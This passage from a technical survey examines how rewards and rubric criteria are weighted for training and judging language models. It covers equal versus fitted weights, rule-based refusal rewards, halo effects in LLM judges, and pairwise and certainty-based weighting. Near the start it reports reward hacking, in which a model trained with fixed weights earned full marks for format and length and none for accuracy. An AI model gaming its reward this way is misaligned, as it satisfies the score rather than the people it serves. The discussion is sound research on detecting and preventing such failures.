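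*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does use named attributes. It describes training the small model Qwen3-4B on rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With the weights kept equal throughout training, the average score on these attributes rose from 57.9 to 78.9. One adaptive scheme, which gave more weight to whichever attribute had improved most recently, also reached 78.9. Another, which favoured the attribute with the lowest score, reached 78.7.

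The flat maximum would predict such a result if the three attributes rise together, as helpfulness and correctness did in HelpSteer2. These schemes changed the weights during training, not from prompt to prompt, so their results don't refute the case for ArmoRM's gate. But in a separate experiment with rewards for accuracy, format and length, fixed weights led to answers that earned full marks for format and length and none for accuracy.

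### Yes-or-no propositions added to a reward model

Prompt-dependent weights are most clearly justified when a criterion should raise the reward on some prompts and lower it on others. For example, a model should refuse some requests and answer others, so no fixed weight on "refuses" works for both. Mu and colleagues sorted requests into three types, each with its own rules for what counts as a good response: requests the model should refuse briefly, requests it should decline with empathy, such as those about self-harm, and requests it should answer.

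An LLM judge then estimates the probability that each of a set of short propositions is true of the answer, for instance that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user. Mu and colleagues chose this format because they had seen language models classify single features more accurately than they rated whole answers against a long policy. Dawes had drawn a similar conclusion about people. A weighted sum of the features goes on top of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

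total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The reward has 18 to 23 features (the φ's), depending on the type of request. To fit the weights, the team generated four answers of known quality to each prompt. The fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better answer's total reward isn't at least one point higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per request type were enough. That is 13 to 17 prompts per weight, close to Dawes's rule of thumb for fitted weights, though each prompt supplied several comparisons.

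The formula is linear in its features but not in the propositions, so a sum of the original yes-or-no marks could not reproduce it. Five of the features are the probabilities that an answer belongs to classes such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content", which the team calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. Suppose a refusal has a 0.9 probability of containing an apology, 0.9 of clearly declining and 0.1 of being free of judgmental language. The product is about 0.08, so one failure almost removes the credit for an ideal refusal. The real calculation also rescales the class probabilities to add to 1.

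Human evaluators compared the resulting language model with two others on how often each avoided unsafe content and how often it answered harmless requests. An F1 score combines the two rates and is low if either is low. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, the one trained with human safety feedback 91.7, and the one trained with the helpfulness reward alone 95.8. The lead over human feedback is clear, but the 1.3-point lead over helpfulness alone is only slightly larger than its standard error, although a larger automated test found a 2.3-point lead.

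Mu and colleagues also replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones for the five classes: 1 for an ideal answer, ⅓ for one with minor faults of style, −⅓ for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. They tested these weights both unscaled and multiplied by ten. The table below gives automated results for a smaller language model, in percent. The headings of the two middle columns in the published table are evidently swapped, so the figures here follow the description in the paper's text.

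| Weights on the rules | Ideal style when refusing | Avoids unsafe content | Answers harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 76.7 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Evenly spaced | 2.9 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Evenly spaced, times ten | 67.5 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

Hand-set weights did about as well as fitted ones on F1, as Dawes would have expected. The fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals but slightly more unsafe content. The results for refusal style show a limit to the argument for simple weights. The two hand-set rules use the same proportions, so they rank answers identically when used alone. When they are added to a helpfulness reward, the overall size of their weights determines how often they can outweigh it, and the smaller version almost never produced the right style. Someone who chooses equal weights within a rubric therefore still has to decide how much the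 whole rubric should count against any other reward.

### Features recovered from preference data

In the three designs so far, people choose the attributes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead look for them in the data. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", from examples where the feature is strong. A logistic regression, the same kind of rule that Cao and colleagues fitted to LLM judges, then uses the features to predict which answer people chose.

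Across seven datasets, the regression on these features had an average AUC of 0.672. AUC measures how well a rule ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A reward model trained on the same preferences reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. The team had removed questions with objectively correct answers, which embeddings are unlikely to judge well, so these results cover only subjective questions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier account of the method, reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictive signal.

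Like Dawes's correlations, these figures don't show how well the rule would predict the grader's own scores. Running the same regression on the reward model's choices would show this.

The weights vary widely. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 48 percentage points, holding length constant. Being direct and relevant raised it by 36 points, and making the answer depend on individual circumstances raised it by one point. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare models, refusing a request lowered the predicted chance of winning by 31 points.

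An attribute's effect can also change sign between datasets. Jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Informal language helps on LMArena but has the largest negative effect in PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, while the majority prefer lists. Giving each annotator a personal weight for this feature, learned from up to 16 conversations, improved AUC by up to 1.1%.

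Including the prompt in the embeddings brought no consistent improvement, which is surprising given such reversals. Movva and colleagues suggest that answers often reveal what the prompt asked. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" states the budget. Their test also kept the same weights for every prompt and changed only the description of the answers, so it is weak evidence against a gate like ArmoRM's.

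The strongest evidence that the features matter to reward models comes from an experiment that reversed some of the training labels. On LMArena, visitors often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

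Other researchers look for such features inside the model. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model on a small set of features from a language model's internal layers. For questions about common misconceptions, four of the ten most prominent features concern whether a statement is correct, but others respond to joking or to concluding remarks, which are less obvious reasons to reward an answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts from attributes chosen in advance and uses controlled rewrites of answers to train separate dimensions within a reward model for length, sycophancy and confidence. A separate term captures whatever the rewrites have in common, so that a side effect of rewriting isn't mistaken for a preference about length.

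## Why equal stated weights give unequal influence

Explicit aggregation avoids the hidden weights of a reward model because anyone can read the rubric's points. But those points alone don't determine how much each criterion affects the ranking. A criterion can only separate answers that receive different marks on it, so its influence also depends on how the marks vary, which the rubric's author doesn't control.

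### Criteria that almost every answer meets

Suppose a rubric has three yes-or-no criteria worth one point each. Half of all answers meet the first, 90% meet the second and 98% meet the third, and meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another. A yes-or-no mark with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). Because the marks are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the total score.

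| Pass rate | Variance of the mark | Share of the total's variance | Pairs of answers with different marks | Groups of 16 answers with identical marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 70% | 50% | almost none |
| 90% | 0.090 | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 5% | 4% | 72% |

The stated weights are equal, but the first criterion accounts for about 13 times as much of the variance as the third. A criterion that only 2% of answers meet would have as little influence as one that 98% meet.

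Dawes standardised his cues before adding them, so this rubric isn't equally weighted in his sense. Standardising the marks here amounts to giving the third criterion 3.6 times as many points as the first. The new total would correlate at 0.91 with the old one, so most rankings would change little. The change would matter mainly for the 2% of answers that fail the third criterion. Whether they should lose one point or 3.6 depends on how bad the failure is, which the pass rate doesn't measure. If the criterion is "does not recommend a lethal dose", a low effective weight may only mean that nearly all the answers are safe.

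In GRPO, a criterion's stated weight can have no effect. Suppose 16 answers get the same marks on everything except the third criterion, which one answer fails. GRPO's scaling then gives the failing answer −3.9 whether the criterion is worth one point or ten.

A criterion can also have a large variance without being useful. A judge that marked by tossing a coin would have a pass rate of 50%, which gives the largest possible variance. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish how much a criterion should count from how much its mark reveals about an answer's quality. They describe each criterion with two quantities from the theory of school tests. Difficulty is the level of quality at which half of the answers meet the criterion, and discrimination is how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. A small network predicts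 both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the level of quality that best explains all of an answer's marks.

When trained with this reward, the small model Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than with ordinary points, averaged over four datasets, though each result comes from a single training run. Differences in discrimination seem to have mattered little. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted each mark from the same answer's other marks, letting discrimination vary raised the AUC only from 0.794 to 0.795.

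### Korean essays at the top of the scale

A criterion's influence also depends on which answers are compared. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the marks that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. Students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

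The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44. The models' essays received the maximum score in all 72 ratings of spelling and standard usage, and in 70 of the 72 ratings of register (whether the language suited the genre). These two criteria are worth 15 of the 100 points but account for 44.7% of the gap.

The table shows six of the 16 criteria. The last column compares Qwen2 and Solar, the models with the highest and lowest average totals.

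| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Models minus students | Qwen2 minus Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 | 0.00 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 | +0.06 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 | +2.22 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 | +1.11 |
| Register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 | −0.28 |
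| Depth of evidence | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 | +1.39 |
| All 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 | +8.27 |

Spelling contributes more than any other criterion to the gap between models and students, but nothing to the gap between Qwen2 and Solar. Creative content contributes most to the gap between those two models, though it counted against the models when they were compared with students. If a developer used GRPO to train one of these models on such marks, the ten points for spelling would probably have no effect.

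The scoring scale causes some of the unequal influence. An essay gets all ten points for spelling if its errors stay below 1% of the word count, so a flawless essay and a nearly flawless one get the same spelling score. A stricter threshold might separate them, but changing the weight can't, because the difference between their spelling scores is zero at any weight.

The criteria that still separate the models' essays are not always reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' average mark was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.36 for creative expression. When Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the models' lead grew from 18.35 to about 21 points. These are human marks on a small sample, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. But a ceiling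 on the marks would have the same effect with an LLM judge.

### When the judge separates some criteria more sharply

Two criteria can have the same pass rate and still affect the score unequally, because a judge may respond strongly to one and weakly to the other. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, by Zhengyuan Fan and colleagues, measures this with a criterion's "reward gain", which is the average mark for answers that truly meet the criterion minus the average mark for answers that don't.

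Their judges answer yes or no to each criterion, and the mark is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". A 90% probability of "yes" gives a mark of 2.2, and 99.9% gives 6.9, so the judge's confidence can greatly affect the mark. For the judge Mistral-7B on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 9. The gains also varied with plain yes-or-no marks, averaging 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because each gain comes from one small group of answers.

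The gain leads to an exact formula for the difference between two answers' rewards. Any mark on criterion k can be written as

mark = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

Here aₖ is the average mark for answers that fail the criterion and Δₖ is the gain. Yₖ is 1 if the answer truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and εₖ is whatever remains. The reward R is the average of the K marks. Subtracting answer j's reward from answer i's cancels every aₖ. Writing each gain as the average gain Δ̄ plus its distance from that average then gives

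Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K + (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) + (1/K) Σ (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ)

The base signal, Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K, where S is the number of criteria an answer meets, depends only on how many more criteria one answer meets than the other. The next term, the imbalance, favours the answer that meets the high-gain criteria. The last term, the residual, contains the judge's departures from its own typical marks.

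Suppose three criteria have gains of 6, 2 and 1, which average 3, and the residuals are zero. Answer A meets the second and third criteria, and answer B meets only the first. The base signal favours A by 1, but the imbalance is (−1 − 2 − 3)/3 = −2, so B wins by 1 despite meeting fewer criteria. If A had met the first two criteria and B only the third, the imbalance would have been +1.33, increasing A's lead from 1 to 2.33.

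Fan and colleagues count a pair as correctly ranked when the answer that meets more criteria gets the higher reward. The correct ranking therefore comes from an equal-weight rule applied to the true labels, and it doesn't show which answer a person would prefer. Mistral-7B ranked 99.00% of PointRubric pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one. Some difference was inevitable because the imbalance is part of the reward. A stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, showed a smaller difference on the same data (98.08% against 94.25%).

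Rescaling the marks so that every criterion has the same gain, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. Their rescaling used the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. For Qwen3.6-27B on a second dataset, RubricHub-6, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

Rescaling also divides the residuals by the gain. A typical residual of 2 shrinks to 0.1 when the gain is 20, but only to 1 when the gain is 2. The rescaled total therefore gives much more influence to the noise in marks that barely separate good answers from bad ones. Unequal gains can be useful because they reduce the influence of criteria that the judge can hardly assess.

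Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one mark can move the reward. For each group of answers, they sort all the marks, split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, and find the median of each. They then raise any mark below the lower median to that median, reduce any mark above the upper median to that one, and leave the rest unchanged. This clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% in the Mistral example and from 36.99% to 42.12% in the Qwen example.

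Clipping improved the ranking of pairs only slightly. Among about 6,000 pairs with a nonzero imbalance, across both judges and both datasets, it corrected 74 rankings and spoiled 35. The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and tested it on WritingBench, where another AI model scores the writing. The score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw marks, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped marks, averaged over three runs. GRPO uses the size of reward differences as well as their order, so one extreme mark can distort an update even when the ranking is right, which may explain the larger effect on training.

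### Equal, official and learned weights

PointRubric also comes with official weights of 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues treated the ranking by official total as correct and compared three ways of weighting the judges' marks. The learned weights came from a small network trained on labelled examples. The table shows the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly with equal weights, and the change in percentage points with the other two sets.

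| Form of the marks | Mistral, equal weights | Mistral, change with official | Mistral, change with learned | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, change with official | Qwen, change with learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.82 | 0.00 | +0.38 | 81.57 | −0.76 | −0.19 |
| Yes or no | 30.71 | +1.34 | +2.11 | 56.81 | +1.73 | +5.19 |
| Probability | 74.47 | 0.00 | +0.58 | 81.38 | −0.96 | +0.58 |
| Wins, ties and losses | 70.63 | −0.38 | +1.54 | 78.69 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
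| Clipped | 80.23 | −0.38 | +1.42 | 81.00 | +0.38 | +1.92 |

The official weights define the correct ranking here, yet they beat equal weights in only four of the ten comparisons and did worse in another four. Fan and colleagues point out that a criterion's real coefficient is its weight multiplied by its gain, so when gains are uneven, the criteria's influence can differ from what the official weights intend. Learned weights can partly correct for this, and they beat equal weights in nine comparisons.

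Most of the differences are small. Each group accounts for about 0.19 percentage points, which means many of the differences come from fewer than ten groups. The form of the marks mattered far more than the weights. Mistral's yes-or-no marks produced so many ties that no choice of weights got even a third of the groups right.

### One impression behind every mark

The marks may not be independent judgments, because the halo effect can affect all of them. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem, "criteria entanglement", in which longer lists of criteria give the marks more ways to interfere with one another.

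Halo changes the effective weights of a rubric without changing its stated points. Suppose four criteria are worth one point each, and a wrong answer makes a poor impression, so the judge also takes 0.2 points off each of the other three. Correctness then moves the total by 1.6 points instead of 1. If fluent writing creates the impression instead, fluency gets the extra weight, even if no criterion mentions it.

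Halo can mislead anyone estimating a judge's weights because it makes almost any linear rule look accurate. A judge might form its overall verdict from correctness alone and then mark five criteria, including correctness and style, so that each mark equals the verdict plus independent noise with the same variance as the verdict. An equal-weight sum of the marks would have a correlation of 0.91 with the verdict. Giving any one criterion three times the weight of the others would lower that only to 0.89. Regression would give all five criteria equal weights, which suggests that style matters as much as correctness, but improving only an answer's style would not change the verdict.

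Good answers are often good in several ways, so correlated marks don't prove a halo effect. Yazdani and colleagues model an answer's marks as related only through one underlying quality. That quality could be real or an impression that the judge forms again each time it reads the answer.

### An audit whose result reversed

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people. The audit covered 2,377 essays and 12 judges, and Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The Portuguese essays were practice answers for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked on five competencies. The English essays came from a public collection in which two trained raters had scored each essay.

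To separate halo from real quality, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli then measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals (the differences between actual and predicted marks) for different competencies. If these residuals rise and fall together, something beyond the essay's estimated quality is pushing the marks in the same direction.

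The LLM judges averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, and the human raters averaged 0.148 on two sets of English ones. The difference just exceeded the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the two averages came from different essays, languages and marking schemes. The human values also differed widely between the two English sets. They ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 in one and were 0.26 in the other.

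Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one model to everybody's marks. The result reversed:

| English essay set | LLM judges, median | LLM judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The humans' halo had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although their marks hadn't changed. A likely reason is that the judges outnumbered the humans and so largely determined each essay's estimated quality. A human who thought an essay was better than the judges did would then have positive residuals on every trait, which count as halo even if the human was right. An impression most of the judges shared would count as quality and disappear from their residuals. The second comparison is fairer in that it uses the same essays and traits, but it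 may be biased in the judges' favour.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The second comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted it. The audit gives no good reason to think LLM judges have more halo than trained raters, but it doesn't show that they have less.

### Marking one criterion at a time

Sunkavalli also tested whether scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces halo, using 125 of the Portuguese essays and six of the cheaper judges. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. This test was also exploratory, but it compared the same judges on the same essays, so it avoids the main problem with the human comparison.

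In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, less halo didn't clearly mean more accurate marks. The paper compares separate and whole-rubric marking for three judges on nine sets of criteria. The two methods were within five percentage points of each other in accuracy in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. Whole-rubric marking was significantly more accurate in two of the remaining four and significantly less accurate in the other two. Both improvements were on one set of learner essays, where whole-rubric marking raised accuracy by about six points.

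Between 12% and 24% of individual marks still changed when a judge switched methods. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, since 7% to 14% of marks changed when the judges repeated the whole-rubric marking on a sample.

These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's. Marking each criterion separately could make a judge's errors less alike across criteria without reducing their number. The human labels may also contain halo. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine sets, the human ratings of correctness and helpfulness are nearly interchangeable, so a judge whose marks all follow one impression could agree with them quite well. Accuracy against such labels is therefore a poor test of whether the marks are independent.

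Separate marking took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges write an explanation for every criterion under either method. The extra cost seems reasonable for a developer who wants to know which criteria determine a reward.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, go further by comparing answers on one criterion at a time. They argue that a single number for a whole rubric gives the model too little information about which criterion earned the reward. For each criterion, a judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and an answer's mark is the share of its comparisons it wins. The reward is a weighted sum of these marks. On a fiction benchmark, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained on whole-rubric ratings. The method also introduces the criteria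 gradually, which may explain part of the difference.

Win rates also change the effective weights. Every comparison has a winner, so even a criterion that all the answers meet can affect the ranking. If a judge ranks 16 answers consistently on a criterion, their win rates have a variance of 0.094, whatever the pass rate. If it picks winners at random because the answers are equally good, the expected variance is 0.017. The criterion then affects the ranking less than the others do, but only by adding noise.

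## Equal, expert-set and learned weights compared

A criterion's effective weight often differs from its stated one, but this matters to a developer only if other weights would work better. Researchers have tested this by checking whether a reweighted rubric agrees more often with people about which of two answers is better, or by training a model on the reweighted scores and measuring how good it becomes. The cleanest tests change only the weights, because better criteria or a better judge would also improve the results.

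### Where the weights hardly mattered

*From Structure to Validity* describes one such test. A language model first rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and these ratings were the starting weights. One alternative lowered the weights of criteria whose marks tend to rise and fall together. Another arranged the criteria in a hierarchy and combined the marks branch by branch. A third did both.

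With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the starting weights picked the preferred answer in 73.2% of pairs and the alternative weights in 72.2% to 72.6%. With Llama 3.1 405B, the starting weights reached 73.0% and the alternatives 71.3% to 73.3%. The only improvement was 0.27 percentage points, or at most four of the 1,500 prompts in the analysis. Better criteria helped more than different weights, with one method for writing them raising accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across six benchmarks, compared with criteria that a model wrote in a single step. The method splits broad requirements into narrower ones, removes those that are unclear or redundant, and tests the rest on sample answers.

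The test shows that one sensible set of weights did about as well as another. None of the four versions used equal weights, so the test doesn't show whether equal weights would have done as well.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, compared whole systems instead of pairs of answers. They gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents. Former consultants checked each report against about 15 yes-or-no requirements and rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as data integrity and analytical rigour. The final score weighted the checks and the average rating equally, but a zero on any criterion made the whole score zero.

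OpenAI's o3 scored 61.4 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 38.5. Asthana and colleagues tried four other sets of weights, including one that gave the ratings three quarters of the total weight. None changed the ranking or moved any agent's score by more than 1.3 points. By contrast, dropping the rule about zeros raised Claude's score by 11.7 points.

Three of the four tests only moved weight between the checks and the ratings, which could hardly have changed the order of the models. On average, o3 did better than Gemini on both halves of the score, and Gemini did better than Claude on both, so without the rule about zeros, no positive weights on the two halves could have reversed the order. The halves also had a correlation of 0.80. If they had the same spread, even the version with three quarters of the weight on the ratings would correlate with the original at about 0.99.

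Putting much more weight on a single criterion could have changed the order, because Gemini averaged slightly higher than o3 on analytical rigour (1.77 against 1.73), and Claude averaged higher than Gemini on relevance and on format. The ranking also depends on whether one compares average scores or counts wins. o3 had the higher average, but Gemini had the best report on more of the 70 tasks (26.3 against 24.8, with ties shared). Asthana and colleagues didn't report how often new weights changed the winner on individual tasks.

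### A wrong answer that wins on style

The case for unequal weights is strongest when one criterion in a rubric matters far more than the others. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, an answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

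Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time. For each pair, the model gets the user's prompt and the full rubric and picks the criterion that should count more. It does this twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and a criterion wins only if the model picks it both times. The results go into a table of weight ratios. If the ratio for a win is set to 3, the winner should weigh three times as much as the loser, and a draw counts as 1.

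Suppose the Paris rubric has only three criteria, and correctness beats both the heading and the closing, which draw with each other. The table is then

| | Correct | Heading | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Here they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct answer scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 under equal weights. A ratio of 2 would produce a tie. With a ratio of 3 and two more style criteria that only the wrong answer meets, the wrong answer would score higher, by 0.57 to 0.43.

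Comparisons can contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no weights can satisfy all three. When a table of comparisons is too inconsistent, the model is shown its earlier reasons and compares every pair again. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

Yang and colleagues tested these weights on six benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 to compare the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to mark the answers. Every method used the same criteria and marks. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method gave the preferred answer the higher score, counting ties as half. "Importance labels" follow the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, which sorts criteria into levels such as essential and optional.

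| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers assigned all at once | Importance labels | Less weight for correlated criteria | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
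| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

Weights from pairwise comparisons beat equal weights on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once gained almost nothing. Asking for all the comparisons in one request lost most of the benefit, and on JudgeBench it did slightly worse than equal weights. The full method needs 90 requests for a rubric with ten criteria, but the weights then apply to every answer to the same prompt.

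The 2.6-point average gain is probably a little too high, because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, although any ratio of at least 2 gave similar results. With four other judges, the gain over equal weights averaged 1.75 points and was positive in 23 of 24 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights reached 58.9% with GPT-4.1-mini's marks and 80.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

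### Overlapping criteria

Equal weights also overcount a quality when several criteria describe it. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation meets three nearly identical criteria.

Splitting one quality into three criteria triples its weight under equal weighting, so the weight each quality gets depends on how finely the criteria's author divides it. If three criteria always receive the same mark and a fourth is unrelated to them, the equal-weight total correlates at only 0.89 with a total that counts each of the two qualities once.

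To address this, the instructions for the pairwise comparisons include a rule that a duplicate matters less than a specific, unique requirement. If the model rates the fourth criterion three times as important as each of the three duplicates, that criterion gets half the total weight and the duplicates share the other half. But the model has to recognise the overlap from the wording, and if it rates all four criteria as equally important, the triple credit remains.

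Lowering the weights of criteria with correlated marks needs no such judgment, but it reduces the weight of different qualities that good answers tend to share, as well as duplicates. For example, an accurate answer may also be complete, and a user may want full credit for both. This method still beat equal weights by 1.7 points on average in Yang and colleagues' test, about as much as importance labels did.

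### Weighting by the judge's certainty

Criteria also differ in how reliably a judge can mark them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, give the example of an anxious user who asks how to handle an interview. The judge wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone, and because of that one mark the curt answer beats a warmer one that people preferred. The paper's method gives less weight to marks the judge is unsure about.

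The judge marks each criterion six times, with six wordings of the same instructions, and the majority decides the mark. The weight comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on labelled examples to estimate how much to trust a new prediction. The labelled examples here are about 2,000 marks with known correct answers, and the error for each is the share of the six votes that were wrong. For a new mark, the weight is roughly the share of labelled examples whose error was at least as large as the share of votes against the majority.

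A unanimous mark gets a weight of 1. If the judge was unanimous and right on 80% of the labelled examples, a new mark with one dissenting vote gets a weight of only about 0.2. An answer that passes three criteria unanimously and fails two by five votes to one then scores 3/(3 + 0.4), or 0.88, compared with 0.60 under equal weights. If new marks resemble the labelled ones, the method guarantees that at most 10% of all marks are both correct and given a weight of 0.1 or less, and the same holds for any other percentage and its corresponding weight.

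Pan and colleagues tested the method with three judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3. The table shows the published accuracies in percent, averaged over the three judges. Repeated marking can improve the marks as well as the weights, so the middle columns separate the two effects.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Majority marks, equal weights | Single marks, certainty weights | Majority marks, certainty weights |
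|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| ResearchQA | 62.4 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 73.5 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 76.9 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 67.8 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 75.0 |

Majority marks alone added 1.2 points on average, certainty weights alone added 2.7, and the two together added 4.7. The individual gains ranged from 1.5 to 13.4 points.

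Even these gains are small compared with the effect of changing the criteria. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-audited rubrics with ones written by a language model, equal-weight accuracy fell from 79.1% to 53.2%, barely better than guessing. Certainty weights raised it to only 54.5%. This fits Dawes's advice that the main task is choosing what to look at.

Weighting criteria by the judge's certainty can also favor less important ones. If certainty is high that an answer has a heading but low that its dose is safe, the heading gets more weight. The weights change from one answer to the next, so they aren't a fixed linear rule, and a developer couldn't use the rubric alone to predict what the grader will reward.

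### How well experts set weights

Experts can assign the points instead. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that people had written for professional tasks and for work in a computer terminal. For each task, they had a panel of five experts vote on whether each criterion was essential, then calculated the rank correlation between the votes and the rubric's weights. This correlation is 1 if the votes and weights rank the criteria in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

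The panel gave every criterion the same rating in 12 of the rubrics, so correlations could be computed for the other 48. The correlation between a criterion's points and how essential the panel rated it averaged only 0.195. In 10 rubrics it was negative, meaning that criteria with more points tended to be rated less essential.

GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, in roles such as a cardiologist or a clinical documentation auditor. When the model and the rubric's author disagree, either could be wrong. A yes-or-no vote on whether a criterion is essential is also a rough measure of how many points it deserves, and five votes allow only six possible totals.

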